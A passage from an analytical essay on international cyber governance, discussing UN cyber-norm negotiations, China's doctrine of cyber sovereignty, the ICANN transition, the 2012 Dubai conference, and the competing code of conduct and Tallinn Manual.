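However, the difficulty of attribution does not explain why the talks deadlocked when they did. Attribution was no easier in 2015, when the experts agreed, than in 2017, when they failed to agree. Relations between the major powers had changed more. In 2016, for example, the United States accused Russia of interfering in its presidential election. This fits Lang's second reason, the unequal strengths and different interests of the major powers.

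Lang treats the lack of binding rules as a failure, but some governments did not want binding rules. The United States and its allies have generally argued that existing law is enough, and they worry that governments could use a new treaty to justify controlling what people say online. The voluntary norms were close to what they wanted. Their opposition could be counted as a difference in interests, but it changes the explanation of why there are no binding rules, because even perfect attribution of cyberattacks would not produce a treaty that several powerful states oppose.

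Lang's third reason, the need to balance states against non-state actors and development against security, came up again in 2026. At the Global Mechanism, objections kept some outside organisations from taking part. Some states complained of lost expertise, while others replied that the agreed procedure allowed objections and helped to keep politics out of the discussions (UNIDIR). On development, a government with little money and few engineers may reasonably prefer to connect its villages before it pays for the security that the norms recommend. These difficulties slow the talks, but they seem less decisive than the rivalry between major powers, which could agree not to attack hospitals without resolving either difficulty.

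### Shared threats, red lines and limits on use

Lang proposes that negotiators begin with threats that all countries face, such as cybercrime and failures that could spread through the whole network. The best evidence for this approach is the UN convention against cybercrime, which more than sixty states signed in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention has not yet led to a similar treaty on states' own cyber operations.

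The next step would be informal talks on red lines, leading to a negative list of forbidden acts. Lang would reinforce the list with promises of positive conduct and build trust gradually. Combining the two makes sense because nobody can see a government refraining from an attack. If two states put attacks on hospitals on the list and also promise to help when criminals on their territory attack a hospital, each can at least see whether the other responds to requests for help. Dominioni and Persi Paoli also name a step-by-step approach among the conditions that made consensus possible in the OEWG.

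Lang also wants negotiators to avoid traditional arms control and to limit the use of cyber capabilities rather than their possession. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a cyber capability consists largely of code, skilled people and knowledge of flaws in other people's software. Companies use much the same tools to test their defences. A government that showed its tools to inspectors would risk making them useless, because the owners of the vulnerable software could then fix it.

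The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent. It banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states keep them. The main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because each expected the other to reply in kind. But soldiers under a gas attack usually knew which army had launched it. A limit on the use of cyber capabilities depends on identifying the attacker, which is much harder. Lang would presumably start, as the 2022 article suggests, with the most aggressive acts, those that could cause a major emergency or escalate a conflict. Victims have the strongest reasons to investigate these acts, and their allies to help them.

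The United States has briefly tried something like a negative list. In June 2021, a month after the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits. The list was an American demand rather than an agreement, and it covered so much of the economy, from dams to shopping centres, that it hardly distinguished the worst attacks from the rest. The two governments began to talk about ransomware, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil gang at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended.

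## Cyber sovereignty and the dispute over who governs

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that a state's supreme authority at home and independence abroad extend to its networks, users and data. Chinese diplomats have promoted it heavily since President Xi endorsed it at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. A government that accepts the claim will probably also want governments, rather than companies and engineers, to make the final decisions about how the internet works.

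### What China's scholars claim for the state

The fullest Chinese statement is *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which went through four versions between 2019 and 2023. Version 3.0 (2021), the collective text on whose panel Lang sat, defines cyber sovereignty as a state's internal supremacy and external independence over the infrastructure, entities, behaviour, data and information in its territory, and derives four rights:

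- independence, meaning that a state chooses its own internet policies and model of governance without outside interference;
- equality, meaning that it takes part in international governance and rule-making on the same footing as other states;
- jurisdiction, meaning that it can legislate, administer and judge at home, and can reach some conduct abroad that has a genuine and substantial connection to it;
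- cyber-defence, meaning that it can build up its security and protect itself by lawful means under the UN Charter.

Version 1.0 (2019) claimed supremacy over a country's own networks, information and "network governance", without specifying their location. Version 2.0 (2020) limited the claim to things inside the state's territory and dropped governance from the list, which made the claim easier to reconcile with ordinary international law.

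Version 3.0 also gives states a duty not to enter another country's systems without permission or engage in surveillance, theft or sabotage there. Read literally, this forbids ordinary espionage, which Xi and Obama deliberately left out of their 2015 promise. No major power acts as if it accepts such a rule.

Version 4.0 (2023) keeps the definition, and an annex describes practice in seven countries, including China, Russia, Mexico and Tanzania. A new chapter covers artificial intelligence, data, satellite internet, "long-arm jurisdiction" (applying one's own laws to conduct abroad) and the cutting of trade and technology links. It accuses "certain countries", most obviously the United States, of abusing long-arm jurisdiction. Since the same text allows any state to exercise jurisdiction over conduct abroad that is closely connected to it, the disagreement is over how close the connection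 must be.

### From cables to content

Lang argued in 2014 that states would intervene in cyberspace because its cables, routers and companies all lie within some state's jurisdiction. This is hard to dispute, since a government can order a telephone company to disconnect a customer or send the police to seize a server. Feng Shuai, a researcher in Shanghai, gives a similar historical account in *主权原则及其竞争者* ("The Principle of Sovereignty and Its Competitors", 2022). Feng writes that the engineers who built the internet tried to do without sovereignty, but it returned when cyberattacks, corporate land-grabbing and inequality spread.

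But Lang's argument shows only that some state can intervene, which may not be the one where the users live. Version 4.0 warns that satellite internet could bypass regulators on the ground. Iran complained to the International Telecommunication Union that the American service Starlink was operating there without permission. The union's radio board sided with Iran in 2023, but terminals that Iranians had smuggled in kept working. The United States had jurisdiction over the company, which meets the condition in Lang's argument even though Iran was the state that objected.

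Control of the equipment also doesn't by itself entitle a government to decide what people read. A city owns its streets and can dig them up, but it needs a separate reason to ban a newspaper that people sell on them. *More needs to be done to promote good governance in cyberspace*, a 2022 opinion article in China Daily, overlooks this difference. It observes that states *can* intervene in the flow of information by controlling data. That is true of any state with the technical means, but it doesn't establish when states should intervene.

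Version 3.0 extends sovereignty to content by dividing cyberspace into physical, logical, application and social layers and treating states as sovereign in each. In the physical layer, the state has jurisdiction over cables and basic telecommunications. In the logical layer, it can set its own technical standards as long as they remain compatible with everyone else's. In the application layer, it can "guide" the spread of information and stop foreign organisations from spreading distorted facts or material that endangers public order. These powers need different justifications, and Lang's point about cables and companies supports jurisdiction over infrastructure much better than control over content.

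Yang Fan, a lawyer at Xiamen University, offers a better argument for controlling content in *国家的“浮现”与“正名”*, which divides cyberspace into six layers. Yang finds that states cannot fully bring cyberspace back under sovereignty, because the technology limits them, and that the idea of a global commons holds only for protocols. In the other layers, sovereignty is feasible because states can act through the networks, and necessary because countries disagree deeply about meaning and values. The argument's weakness is that people inside a country disagree about values too. In *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty*, Hao Yeli, a retired major general in the Chinese army, treats the citizen, the state and the international community as separate parties with competing demands.

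An example from the annex to version 4.0 shows why the question is difficult. In June 2021 Twitter deleted a post by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, about unrest in the south-east, and froze his account for twelve hours. Nigeria then suspended Twitter until early 2022. The government's objection was understandable, since a foreign company had restricted an elected president's speech under rules that no Nigerian had voted for. But the suspension also cut off millions of Nigerians who had done nothing wrong from the platform, and in July 2022 a West African regional court ruled that it had violated their freedom of expression.

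Lang advises China to balance sovereignty with connectivity. Version 3.0 contains similar advice, that states should avoid fragmenting the internet. China can easily follow this advice for protocols, since it gains from compatibility as much as anyone, but doing so for content is much harder because its government deliberately blocks sites such as Google and Wikipedia.

### ICANN and the Dubai conference

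Lang sees states bargaining at several levels, and the technical one has produced the longest fight over who governs. Most Western governments favour multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical bodies, civil society and governments govern together. China and Russia have preferred multilateral governance, in which states decide, usually through the United Nations. The Chinese version also includes others. China Daily's *Governance Framework* (2019) invites companies, engineers and citizens to take part, but gives governments the "leading role".

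Much of the dispute has been about the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California. It coordinates the internet's names and addresses, including the root, which is the master list of endings such as .com and .cn. If an ending disappeared from the root, most people would soon be unable to find the websites under it by name.

ICANN described the internet in 2013 as a network of autonomous networks with no single operator, in which users, companies, researchers and governments all had a say. But the US government had more say than other governments, because ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the root. The department seldom used its influence openly, but it did so over content in 2005, when it asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx ending for pornography after thousands of complaints. ICANN approved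 the ending in 2011.

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that all states should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal before the meeting ended. China and Russia were among the 89 delegations that signed the final treaty, out of 144 entitled to sign. The United States and most of Europe refused.

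Lang places this conference at the technical level, as part of the dispute over managing the internet. That fits the withdrawn proposal better than the treaty, which took no powers from ICANN and expressly excluded the content of communications. The Americans objected mainly to provisions on spam and network security, which they thought governments could use to justify censorship, and to an attached nonbinding resolution on the internet. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed the treaty, while India, Kenya and Chile did not, so the split was not simply between the West and the rest, or between democracies and autocracies.

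In March 2014, nine months after Snowden's first leaks, the US Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. China had wanted less American control and more control by governments, but it got only the first. Governments still advise ICANN through a committee, but the board can reject even their unanimous advice if 60 per cent of its members vote to do so.

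After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's internet domains, such as .ru. ICANN refused because its job was to keep the internet working and it had no authority to impose sanctions. The refusal is good evidence against the worst Chinese fear, that Washington could have a rival removed from the internet in a crisis. The fear still has some basis, because ICANN is a Californian organisation that must obey American courts and sanctions law.

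In a submission on global digital governance, China's government continued to call for respect for cyber sovereignty and for the United Nations to lead in making digital rules. In December 2025 the General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of its internet policy and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum suits China because it is a UN meeting, and it suits supporters of the multistakeholder model because anyone can attend and it cannot make binding decisions.

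Chinese companies and engineers now regularly participate in the bodies that Beijing used to criticise. *Multistakeholderism, Fragmentation and the Liberal Order in the Age of Digital Sovereignty*, which draws on interviews with people involved, finds that Chinese participants are joining the existing system rather than trying to break up the internet, while China regulates strictly at home. If so, China has come fairly close to the balance Lang recommends between connectivity abroad and sovereignty at home, though its domestic rules restrict what Chinese users can read.

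### The code of conduct and the Tallinn Manual

The two camps also wrote competing texts on how states should behave. China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent a proposed code of conduct to the United Nations in September 2011, and six states sent a revised version in January 2015. Lang mistakenly dates the original proposal to 2012. Version 3.0, whose panel included Lang, gives the correct years, as does *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China’s Internet Sovereignty Agenda* (McKune and Ahmed, 2018).

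The code is a set of political promises. Under the 2011 version, states would respect one another's sovereignty, not use networks for hostile acts, and help curb information that incites terrorism or secession or harms another country's "spiritual and cultural environment". The 2015 version dropped the last phrase, which could cover almost any foreign film or newspaper.

The *Tallinn Manual* (2013) is a legal textbook by about twenty experts, nearly all from NATO countries. It contains 95 rules, each with a commentary that records where the experts disagreed. Most of the rules concern the use of force and the conduct of war.

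Suppose one state runs a website urging a minority in another state to demand independence, and later disables the second state's water supply. The code treats both acts as offences against sovereignty. The manual covers the attack on the water supply at length, including when the damage amounts to force and how the victim may respond, but contains little about the website.

Lang thought the manual was a useful basis for discussion despite its NATO origin. This was sensible, and other Chinese scholars came to agree. Huang Zhixiong, who later coordinated version 3.0, joined the group that wrote the manual's second edition (2017). That edition's rule that a state must not violate another's sovereignty through cyber operations is close to the position of version 3.0.

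Western governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that existing law contains no such separate rule. Version 3.0 cites official papers from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and New Zealand that all treat it as one. In France's view, even unauthorised entry into French systems can violate it. A Chinese lawyer and a French one can therefore agree that hacking a ministry violates sovereignty but disagree about whether the ministry may block a foreign newspaper.

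### Political control and American dominance

The Western case for multistakeholder governance is partly practical. Leslie Daigle, an internet engineer, says its strength is that it brings together people with different perspectives to solve the same problem (Daigle). The people who run the networks know what will break them, and if no single group makes the final decisions, no government can easily use the system to censor everyone. This argument works well for protocols but less well when participants disagree about what the problem is. Companies can also afford to send far more people to meetings than a charity in Malawi can.

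The other part of the case is suspicion of cyber sovereignty itself. McKune and Ahmed argue that, as China promotes it, cyber sovereignty means the regime's absolute control over its people's digital experience. They quote Ye Zheng, a scholar affiliated with the Chinese army, who warned that giving up sovereignty online would mean losing control over public opinion and could threaten state power. They also report that Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales told the 2015 Wuzhen conference that no government would be able to control what its people know. The official Chinese translation replaced this with a remark about machine translation and added that governments could analyse people's communications.

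McKune and Ahmed chose ten Chinese texts to represent officials, soldiers and academics, so their evidence cannot show how common Ye's view is, but their legal argument doesn't depend on the sample. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that one state's intervention in another's affairs is wrongful when it uses coercion. A foreign journalist who criticises the Chinese government is not usually acting for a state, and criticism persuades rather than coerces. Most of what China blocks as interference therefore does not legally count as interference.

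This shows that the journalist's government has not broken international law, but not that China is forbidden to block the article, since a state can ban many things that violate nobody's sovereignty. To show that the blocking is unlawful, McKune and Ahmed need human rights law, and they argue that official "guidance" of opinion interferes with the right to form one's own. In 1998 China signed the main treaty protecting this right, but it has never ratified it, so the argument is harder to make legally than politically.

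Critics also accuse China of breaking its own principle of cyber sovereignty by hacking targets abroad, including exiles and media organisations. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does not refute the principle, just as American surveillance does not refute the case for a free internet.

Chinese writers reply that the present system is unequal. The United States and Europe built the core of the internet and still hold much of the power over it, although most users now live in developing countries. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance, accuses the West of a double standard for calling cyberspace a "global commons" while strictly protecting its own sovereignty there (Lu, in *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution*). The complaint appeals to governments that remember colonial rule. Grace Yang analyzed official documents and Chinese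 press coverage and found that China promotes cyber sovereignty in language that matches the ideas of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs (Yang, in *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*).

McKune and Ahmed accept that some demands for fairer representation are much needed. They are right, and China's censorship does not make the complaint about American power any less valid. But equality between governments does little for citizens whose own government silences them. Giving African engineers and regulators more seats in the bodies that run the internet would reduce American dominance without requiring anyone to block a website.

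Western governments have also taken up the word "sovereignty". In 2020 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe should regain "technological sovereignty", by which she meant the ability to develop and regulate key technologies on its own terms. European data protection law applies to companies abroad that serve Europeans. Lu lists it with Russia's "sovereign internet" law and American restrictions on Chinese technology as forces that divide cyberspace, but leaves China's own firewall off the list. In 2024 the US Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, partly because it feared that Beijing could influence what Americans watch.

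This is uncomfortably close to the Chinese argument about foreign influence. The European Union went further in March 2022, when it banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, online as well as on television. The main difference is that the targets could challenge the measures before judges the governments did not control. TikTok took its case to the US Supreme Court, and RT's French branch went to a European court. Both lost, but the governments had to defend their reasons in public.
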